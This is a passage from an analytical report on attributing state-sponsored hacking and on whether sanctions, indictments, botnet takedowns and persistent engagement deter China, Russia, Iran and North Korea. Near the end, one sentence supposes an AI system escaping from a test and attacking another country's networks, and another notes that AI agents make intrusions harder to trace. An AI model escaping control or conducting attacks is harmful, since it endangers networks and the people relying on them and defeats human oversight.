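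Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated that the program had been built with a 1990s version of Microsoft's tools, but the program contained text that only much newer versions add. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean malware to mislead investigators, so a match that had seemed nearly conclusive was not evidence of North Korea's involvement.

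Exposing the forgery did not show who had made it. A researcher at FireEye found better evidence by tracing infected documents from the same campaign to their servers. One of the domain names was linked to the 2016 hacking of American state election offices. In October 2020 the United States and Britain blamed Sandworm for the Olympic attack. Russia denies responsibility. The hackers had disguised one program well but not their years of earlier work, which would have been much harder to disguise. Investigators can count only the false flags that somebody has exposed.

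### China's accusations against the United States

China also publishes attributions, and some use the same kinds of evidence. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They said they had found 41 hacking tools, 16 of them identical to NSA tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The hackers had apparently worked American office hours, taken American public holidays off and used American English.

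Hackers can easily fake working hours and language. The tools are better evidence if someone used them before they leaked, because afterwards anyone could download them. The accusation is still plausible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei, and a university that works for China's military would be an obvious target.

More recent accusations name people and dates. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees and blamed them for attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center since 2022, at first through a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service. The United States has not acknowledged any of these operations. As in the French case, the published technical clues are poor evidence against particular people.

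Dakota Cary, the China specialist at SentinelOne, argued in *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024) that Chinese companies rely heavily on leaked American documents and rarely publish technical data that others can test. Cary works for an American company, and Western governments withhold evidence too. But Western companies can publicly contradict a government's findings, as when ESET and CERT Polska disagreed about the Polish attack. A Chinese company such as Qihoo 360 seems very unlikely to contradict the Ministry of State Security in public.

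The Chinese centre has also called the case against Volt Typhoon an American false flag. It cited Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The tool disguises text inside malware and came with examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. Marble is a good reason to distrust foreign words in a program, but it does not show that the CIA planted any in this case, and most of the evidence against Volt Typhoon does not depend on such words.

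### Contractors, shared tools and AI

A contractor can make even good evidence ambiguous. In March 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on Emennet Pasargad, which the French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) calls a private company. In November, France treated the same name as an alias of Shahid Shoostari, the Revolutionary Guard unit, according to Martin. Both descriptions may be correct if the company works so closely with the unit that outsiders cannot tell them apart. Recorded Future thinks Iranian contractors probably adapt to whichever agency gives them work.

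Contractors also share servers. The Hacker News' *Inside Iran's Cyber Playbook* (2024) describes how the company behind the Emennet Pasargad name set up fake hosting businesses that rented server space from European providers. The company supplied servers to its own hackers and to someone in Lebanon who hosted websites affiliated with Hamas. An investigator who attributed everything on those servers to one group would have been wrong, which is a reason for some caution about the shared infrastructure in the French case.

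Many hackers use the same tools as well. In a two-year intrusion at an infrastructure operator in the Middle East, the security company Fortinet found two free, open-source programs, a third that criminals commonly use, and several custom-made ones. The Hacker News' *Iranian Hackers Maintain 2-Year Access to Middle East CNI via VPN Flaws* (2025) reports that Fortinet noticed overlaps with the methods of an Iranian group, Lemon Sandstorm. The custom programs are much more useful for such comparisons than the widely available ones, at least until another group gets a copy.

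AI frameworks such as ARTEX make intrusions harder to trace. Microsoft has linked ARTEX to groups from both China and North Korea. If the two countries' hackers used it equally often, finding it would not make either country a more likely culprit than the other. An AI agent can also work at any hour, write without a non-native speaker's mistakes, and produce code that lacks a particular programmer's habits.

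### What governments choose to publish

A government that publishes convincing evidence can also show the hackers how it caught them. In December 2014, less than four weeks after an attack on Sony Pictures became public, the FBI blamed North Korea, and many security experts doubted the thin evidence. The *New York Times* later reported, partly from unnamed officials, that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If so, the government could not have shown its best evidence without risking that access.

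Whether to publish an attribution is also a political choice. *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) describes how France long avoided naming foreign governments, even when the evidence clearly implicated Moscow. In May 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would name them systematically. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the Assemblée nationale that year that the subject of Russian cyber threats remained partly confidential.

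France now often publishes its technical findings separately from the accusation. On 13 July 2026, CERT-FR (2026) published a technical report on Turla, a set of spying operations that it links to the FSB. The same day, the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed the FSB's Unit 61240 for targeting email accounts at the armed forces ministry since 2017. France may have needed much of those nine years to identify the unit, or it may have known earlier and not said so publicly.

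A government's silence is therefore poor evidence that no state was involved, and it can leave the public with only weaker claims. Outlook India reports that the pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest claimed responsibility for some of the November attacks on European refrigerators, but nobody has verified this. CERT-EU, the cyber agency for EU institutions, treats an Italian newspaper's report of Chinese spying on a government ministry as unconfirmed because the report lacks technical indicators.

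Rid and Buchanan thought governments should usually publish more detail than they are inclined to. Detail makes an accusation more believable, helps other possible victims look for the same intruder, and lets outside experts find mistakes. Kaspersky could expose the forged header in Olympic Destroyer only because it had the malware to examine.

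## Do sanctions, indictments and counter-operations deter state hackers?

On the public evidence, sanctions, indictments and counter-operations probably do not deter state hackers much. Chinese break-ins fell after American pressure in the mid-2010s, although the pressure may not have been the reason, and botnet takedowns have deprived hackers of equipment and slowed them down. But nobody has shown that any response made China, Russia, Iran or North Korea give up hacking Western networks for long. Successful deterrence is also harder to observe than failure, because an attack that a government decides against leaves no trace.

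### Denial, punishment and persistent engagement

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it seem not worthwhile. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example by changing the default passwords at Alder Valley Water, the invented utility. Deterrence by punishment imposes consequences afterwards, such as freezing the bank accounts of the people who broke in.

Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, added entanglement and norms to punishment and denial. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, as might happen if China crippled the banks of a country that buys its exports. Norms are shared expectations about acceptable behaviour, and a state that breaks them may damage its reputation. Punishment requires knowing who the attacker is, but the other three can work fairly well without that knowledge. A good password, for example,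 can keep hackers out whoever they are.

Nye thought it misleading to compare cyber deterrence with nuclear deterrence, because the United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack. He found crime a better comparison, since the police try to discourage burglary without expecting to end it. In his view, whether deterrence works depends on whom a government wants to deter and from what. For example, *Deterrence in cyberspace*, a 2019 column in The Strategist, suggests that entanglement, or mutual dependence between states, can influence a major state such as China, while North Korea trades much less and so has less to lose.

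In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong tool for most state hacking. Because networks are connected, every state can constantly reach weaknesses in every other state's systems, and new software keeps adding more. A state can gain a lot by quietly exploiting them, without threatening anyone or starting a war. The usual American threats do not help much because they promise violence out of proportion to the harm, as a War on the Rocks review of the book explains, and few people would believe that the United States would carry them out over copied files.

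The three therefore want governments to keep the initiative by finding their own weaknesses first and disrupting hackers before they reach their targets. Since 2018, U.S. Cyber Command has followed a similar doctrine called persistent engagement, under which it continually disrupts an adversary's cyber operations instead of threatening to retaliate for them. During the American elections in November 2018, it reportedly cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media.

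Persistent engagement is hard to test because, if it works, attacks should achieve less than they otherwise would have, and nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. If deterrence works, by contrast, there should be fewer attacks. The academic supporters of persistent engagement are also not entirely detached from it. Harknett was the first scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the NSA, according to the author's note in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (2021).

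### How large a penalty has to be

If a government values a successful attack at 100 and has a 50% chance of success, it gains 50 on average. If it also has a 10% chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed 500 to outweigh that gain, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an average loss of 50. In general, to deter an attack, the penalty must exceed the value of the attack times the chance of success, divided by the chance of punishment.

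If better defences cut the chance of success to 10%, the expected gain falls to 10 and a penalty of just over 100 is enough. Raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 50% would have the same effect without better defences. This is a good argument for modest penalties that governments impose reliably, because the threat of a 500 penalty may not be credible.

When attempts take little effort, hackers can undo the benefit of better defences by trying repeatedly. A hacker with a 10% chance of success each time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. If each attempt also carries a 10% risk of punishment, the hacker has the same 52% chance of being punished at least once, and the penalty needed to deter them stays at 100. But if the whole campaign carries only a single 10% risk of punishment, the necessary penalty rises to about 520. AI tools that make attempts easier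 to repeat could therefore weaken deterrence even if they never get better at breaking in.

A penalty deters an attack only to the extent that it adds to what a government would suffer anyway. Iran was already at war when American agencies blamed Iran-affiliated hackers for the 2026 attacks on industrial controllers. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026) notes that at least 12 American states reported attacks on water and wastewater utilities in July. It also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. A government whose country is already under attack has less reason to fear sanctions for attacking a waterworks, and may want revenge.

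The numbers in the example are invented, and governments can only guess at the real ones. Governments also have to convince the attacker of the risk, because deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of it.

### What the law allows

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report, but the norm is voluntary and does not clearly cover pre-positioning.

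Governments disagree about whether hacking into another state's systems is by itself illegal under international law. France holds that hacking into French systems can violate its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law has no such specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, Segal (2022) told a congressional commission that the United States and China also disagree about how international law applies to cyberspace and whether a state may hack foreign companies to help its industry.

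The UN Charter lets a state defend itself by force against an "armed attack". Most Western governments would judge whether a cyber attack qualifies by its scale and effects, so one that killed many people would probably qualify and the theft of call records would not. NATO said in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger Article 5, under which the allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. In 2021 it added that several smaller attacks might together be enough. NATO decides case by case and has never invoked the article over a cyber attack.

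Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after hackers disrupted its government services in July 2022. It decided against this and in September broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, which it blamed for the attack. That is among the strongest steps a small state can take short of force, but a second attack hit Albania's border control system within days. Albania blamed Iran for that attack too. Iran denied involvement.

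International law also lets a victim state impose sanctions or expel diplomats whenever it likes, and answer an illegal act with proportionate measures that would otherwise be illegal. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that states would deter more attacks if they collectively punished violations of the norms they have agreed on. This would make punishment both more likely and more severe, but the states would still have to agree on who was responsible and which norm the attacker had broken.

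### The agreement of 2015

The best candidate for successful deterrence is an agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each said his government would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own businesses. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts in May 2014, and in the weeks before the summit its officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. The agreement did not cover spying on governments or gaining access to infrastructure.

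In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state had fallen by about 90% in two years. If the agreement had caused this drop, pressure and diplomacy would have been very effective.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The charges against the army officers fit that date better, as does the upheaval in the Chinese army, which Xi was purging of corruption and would soon reorganise. FireEye pointed to a combination of Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure. The company counted only the break-ins it could detect, so some of the decline may have come from hackers becoming more careful. FireEye still saw 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

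A better test would compare commercial theft with political spying, because the agreement banned only commercial theft. If both fell equally, something other than the agreement was probably the cause. FireEye's 90% figure covers break-ins of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the two changed differently. American officials stopped defending the agreement within a few years. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had broken it, and the following month the United States charged two alleged Chinese hackers with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the thefts.

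### Indictments and sanctions

An indictment rarely leads to a trial, because China, Russia and Iran do not hand over their own hackers. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged seven members of the group APT31, which they said worked for China's Ministry of State Security. The Treasury sanctioned two of them the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*. In March 2025 prosecutors charged 12 more Chinese nationals, including two they described as government officials. The defendants were still at large, according to the department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*.

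Indictments can lead to arrests when the accused travel abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking universities for China's state security ministry to steal research on Covid-19 vaccines. He denies the accusation. A programmer deciding whether to work for a state contractor might now consider the risk of arrest abroad, and this could deter contractors' employees more than career intelligence officers. Nobody has published evidence that Chinese agencies have had trouble recruiting.

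Iran provides a clearer test of sanctions. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned six officials of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command over the attacks on American water controllers. They included Hamid Reza Lashgarian and Mahdi Lashgarian, two of the three men whom France named after the refrigerator attacks of October 2026. If France is right, the sanctions did not stop the two men's organisation from committing a larger act of sabotage less than three years later. The sanctions may have prevented something else, though there is no sign that they did. Such sanctions do little to an official who has no American bank account and never visits the West.

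France responded with similar measures in November. Poireault reports that the government requested international arrest warrants, said it would summon Iran's ambassador, and planned to urge its European partners to impose more sanctions. It also reserved the right to take further steps without announcing them. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio welcomed the plan. He said governments often condemn an attack and then do nothing, which leads attackers to expect almost no consequences.

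It is too early to judge the French response. The second wave of refrigerator attacks began a week before the response, so it is not evidence of whether the response works. A winter with few attacks would also be weak evidence, because many shops have since taken their controllers off the internet.

### Taking down botnets

The United States has had more visible success against the equipment hackers use. With a court's permission, the FBI can seize a botnet's internet domains or remotely delete malware from people's routers without arresting anyone. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) counts three disruptions of Chinese spying botnets since December 2023.

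| Network | In use since | Disrupted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet | February 2022 | December 2023 | Main part largely defunct, but a sister network more than doubled |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 | September 2024 | Its operators tried to stop the takedown and failed |
| QScan and QTRouter | Unknown, though their operators have worked for China since at least 2018 | August 2026 | Both stopped working, with no public sign yet of a replacement |

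The best-documented case is the KV botnet, which Volt Typhoon used. In January 2024, the FBI announced that it had deleted the botnet's malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the hackers. But the U.S. Department of Justice warned in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that restarting a router would undo the block and let hackers infect the router again.

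The hackers tried to rebuild the botnet within weeks. SC Media's *Volt Typhoon fails to revive botnet after FBI takedown* describes how Lumen's Black Lotus Labs blocked the traffic between the routers and the hackers' servers. In November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that the botnet was back, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet's restoration underway* reports that in a little over a month the hackers had taken over nearly 30% of the internet-visible routers of two Cisco models.

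Lumen's Black Lotus Labs reached a somewhat different conclusion. Its *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* (2026) reports that the part of the botnet that carried the hackers' traffic stayed largely defunct. A sister network called JDY, which searches for vulnerable systems, grew from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500. Lumen and SecurityScorecard may have seen the same revival, because JDY originally consisted only of the two Cisco models that SecurityScorecard described. JDY has since added devices from several other manufacturers. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the American military and associated organisations.

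So the takedown probably destroyed the part that Volt Typhoon relied on most. But at about the same time, the group started hiding behind Silent Train, its constantly changing chains of hijacked devices, which are much harder to find. The hackers kept working, whether the takedown caused this change or they had planned it anyway after Western agencies exposed them in May 2023.

In September 2024 the FBI disconnected Raptor Train, Integrity Technology Group's much larger botnet. The operators tried to stop the FBI by flooding its systems with traffic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, which at least suggests that they valued the botnet. In early 2025 the U.S. government also removed Chinese spying malware from more than 4,000 American computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable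 to Cyber Threats From China* (2026).

The latest takedown came on 26 August 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported the next day that the FBI and the Justice Department had seized domains behind QScan, which searched for vulnerable devices, and QTRouter, which hid where the hackers' traffic came from. QTFY, the group that ran both tools, worked for a Nanjing company whose customers included the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. The group's targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, power companies and a water district. In one campaign, hackers stole data from more than 300 organisations worldwide. Black Lotus Labs saw only espionage and no destructive tools.

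The Justice Department said the seizures had made both platforms inoperable, according to MeriTalk. Uren explains that the seizures worked because the domain addresses were written into the software, a mistake the group can avoid next time. QTFY also keeps nearly a decade of internet scans in a database, and seizing a domain does not erase what QTFY's customers have already learned.

The effect of botnet takedowns depends on how quickly they come. The KV botnet ran for about 22 months before the FBI disrupted it. If hackers need two months to build a replacement (an invented figure), takedowns at this pace leave them without a botnet 8% of the time. To leave them without one half the time, investigators would have to find and disrupt each new botnet within two months. Uren describes a cycle in which Americans discover and disrupt a network and the Chinese rebuild it. He still considers the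 disruptions worthwhile, and the arithmetic gives him some support, since hackers have less cover while they rebuild, but this is closer to repeated suppression than to deterrence.

### Would hitting back start a war?

Some governments hesitate to retaliate because they fear escalation. Experiments so far suggest that people respond to cyber attacks with more restraint than this fear implies.

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had American adults read about attacks on the United States and say how the country should respond. The attacks did similar damage by different means, including cyber and conventional ones. Participants were less willing to retaliate with force against cyber attacks. Kreps and Schneider concluded that people see a firebreak between cyber attacks and armed force, and judge an attack by its means as well as its effects.

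War games with officials and experts have produced similar results. Schneider's earlier study of games held at the U.S. Naval War College from 2011 to 2016 found that players on the American side were reluctant to launch cyber attacks before armed conflict began because they feared escalation. Yet they seldom responded with force when the other side launched such attacks.

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a war game with 580 players in several countries and published the results in 2023. Teams led an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers told some teams of a weakness in their own nuclear command system, gave others a cyber weapon against the rival's, did both for a third group and neither for a fourth. Teams that knew of the weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams with the cyber weapon posed the greater danger because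 they became overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

Players in a game know that nobody will die, and survey participants do not command anything. Most of this research also concerns Americans, so it may not predict how Chinese leaders would react to an intruder in their military networks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, which examined American and Chinese military practices and leaders' views, concluded that accidental escalation through cyber operations in a crisis "cannot be dismissed". The experiments are therefore a good reason to worry less about escalation from peacetime botnet takedowns, but they are much weaker evidence that hacking a nuclear power's command systems would be safe.

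### Threats in kind

A state can also threaten to do to its rival what the rival could do to it. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported, citing current and former officials, that the United States had placed potentially damaging code inside Russia's electricity grid, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for a conflict. President Trump called the report untrue and its publication a "virtual act of treason". The newspaper said national security officials had not objected to publication, which would make sense if they wanted Moscow to know.

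Russia has not caused any known power cut in the United States since 2019, but it had not caused one before then either, so we can infer almost nothing about whether the American threat worked. The threat did not prevent the attack on Viasat in 2022 or the one on Polish energy sites in 2025, although it may never have been meant to protect Poland's wind farms. Gartzke's "use and lose" problem applies here too, since Russia could search its grid and remove the code.

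If the report was right, this was pre-positioning, which American officials condemn when China does it. The United States can argue that it was responding to Russian intrusions in the American grid. China could make a similar argument, and each side would then have a reason to keep its hidden access because the other has it too.

### More offence, or a better mixture?

In January 2026, Matthew Ferren, who had helped write the Biden administration's cyber strategy, criticised the Trump administration for preparing one centred on offensive operations. In *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, he wrote that persistent engagement has worked against the Islamic State's propagandists, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs. He argued that China is different because its networks are hard to get into and each operation takes long preparation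 against a specific target. He added that if the United States takes down one contractor's servers, dozens of other contractors can carry on.

Ferren did not expect threats to work either, because China considers the information and wartime access it gains essential. Washington tried to set red lines against commercial theft in 2015 and more recently against pre-positioning, but in his view China respected neither. He thought only penalties outside cyberspace, such as export controls or restrictions on market access, might change China's behaviour, and he saw little sign that American leaders would accept the downsides. He also warned that constant peacetime operations keep Cyber Command from preparing to support the armed forces in a war.

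By September his recommendations gave offence a larger place. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), agree that American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. They nevertheless want the government to give priority to offensive operations against Chinese campaigns and the infrastructure behind them, to carry out more court-approved takedowns, and to prepare sanctions and export controls together with allies. This is one of four parts of their plan. The others are:

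- better information about Chinese intrusions, including sensors on equipment that controls physical infrastructure and compulsory information-sharing by large technology companies
- more resilient networks, with binding security rules and legal liability for companies that sell insecure products
- a federal government with enough staff to carry out the rest

Ferren and colleagues want to make break-ins harder, stop one break-in from spreading to thousands of other victims, and keep China from gaining influence over American decisions. They do not promise to keep China out. Their plan is mostly denial with some punishment, and it fits the worked example well. Its weakest part is the "credible" penalty, because the plan depends on political will that Ferren could not find in January.

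Some critics think the United States attacks too rarely to deter state hackers. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Digitally Fragile*, an opinion piece, calls American operations capable but sporadic, with no lasting effect. Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubts that more activity would solve this. He accepts that disruption may burden adversaries but thinks it unlikely to bring long-term stability. The takedowns so far fit his view better, though the United States has not tried a campaign as sustained as his opponents want.

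Uren reports that the administration announced in an August 2026 memo that it would recruit private-sector hackers to act against cybercriminals. The memo did not explain how the government would choose their targets. Because the plan concerns criminals, it does not directly test whether more offensive operations would deter a state.

### Trade, hotlines and mutual spying

A government may decide not to use a penalty it has available. In December 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former officials, reported that the United States had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon so as not to endanger a trade truce. Those sanctions would have been a much stronger penalty than the ones the United States had imposed in January 2025 on Sichuan Juxinhe, one of the contractors. If the report is right, Washington decided that trade mattered more, which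 may have given Chinese officials reason to doubt its next threat.

In December 2026, after the suspected Chinese break-ins at American agencies, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." He added that he thought the Americans were better at it, according to Gulf News. The remark was an unusually frank expression of the old tolerance for espionage. That makes it harder to claim that Salt Typhoon crossed a line. Trump was talking about spying, and a president could consistently tolerate that while threatening a severe response to sabotage, but the distinction only helps if the other side clearly understands it.

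On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The announced purpose is narrower than state hacking in general, but the channel could be useful if, for example, an AI system escaped from a test in one country and attacked networks in the other, whose government might mistake this for a deliberate attack.

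Hotlines have a modest record. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk-reduction link for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering with the coming election. Investigators found no sign that Russia changed any votes, but they do not know whether it would have tried without the warning. Hotlines are better suited to clearing up misunderstandings than to stopping deliberate operations.

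### Cutting the defenders

Deterrence by denial requires staff, and CISA lost roughly a third of its own in 2025, according to press reports. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years. After the suspected break-ins of December 2026, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called on the administration to rebuild it, AsiaOne reports. Ferren adds that the administration has made similar cuts to other government cyber defence offices and is rolling back security requirements for infrastructure companies.

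Nobody has shown that the cuts let a particular attack succeed. Many of the weaknesses that hackers exploited in 2026 were years old, and CISA could not have repaired a town's equipment even with its full staff. But fewer people can now warn equipment owners or help them look for an intruder. In the worked example, if the share of attacks that get through rises from 10% to 20%, the penalty needed to deter an attack doubles.

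Simple defences can work quickly when owners have a reason to act. Most of the exposed French refrigeration pages were offline two days after the October attack. After the Iranian attacks, CISA advised American water utilities to take the controllers off the internet, set strong passwords and limit who can connect remotely.

The difficulty is the number of utilities. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 10,000 people. In September 2026 the government started Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial in Texas in which a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, look for weaknesses in water systems and help fix them. Uren points out that the project provides tools but no money for staff. A place like Alder Valley could end up with a thorough list of its weaknesses but still have only two technicians to fix them.
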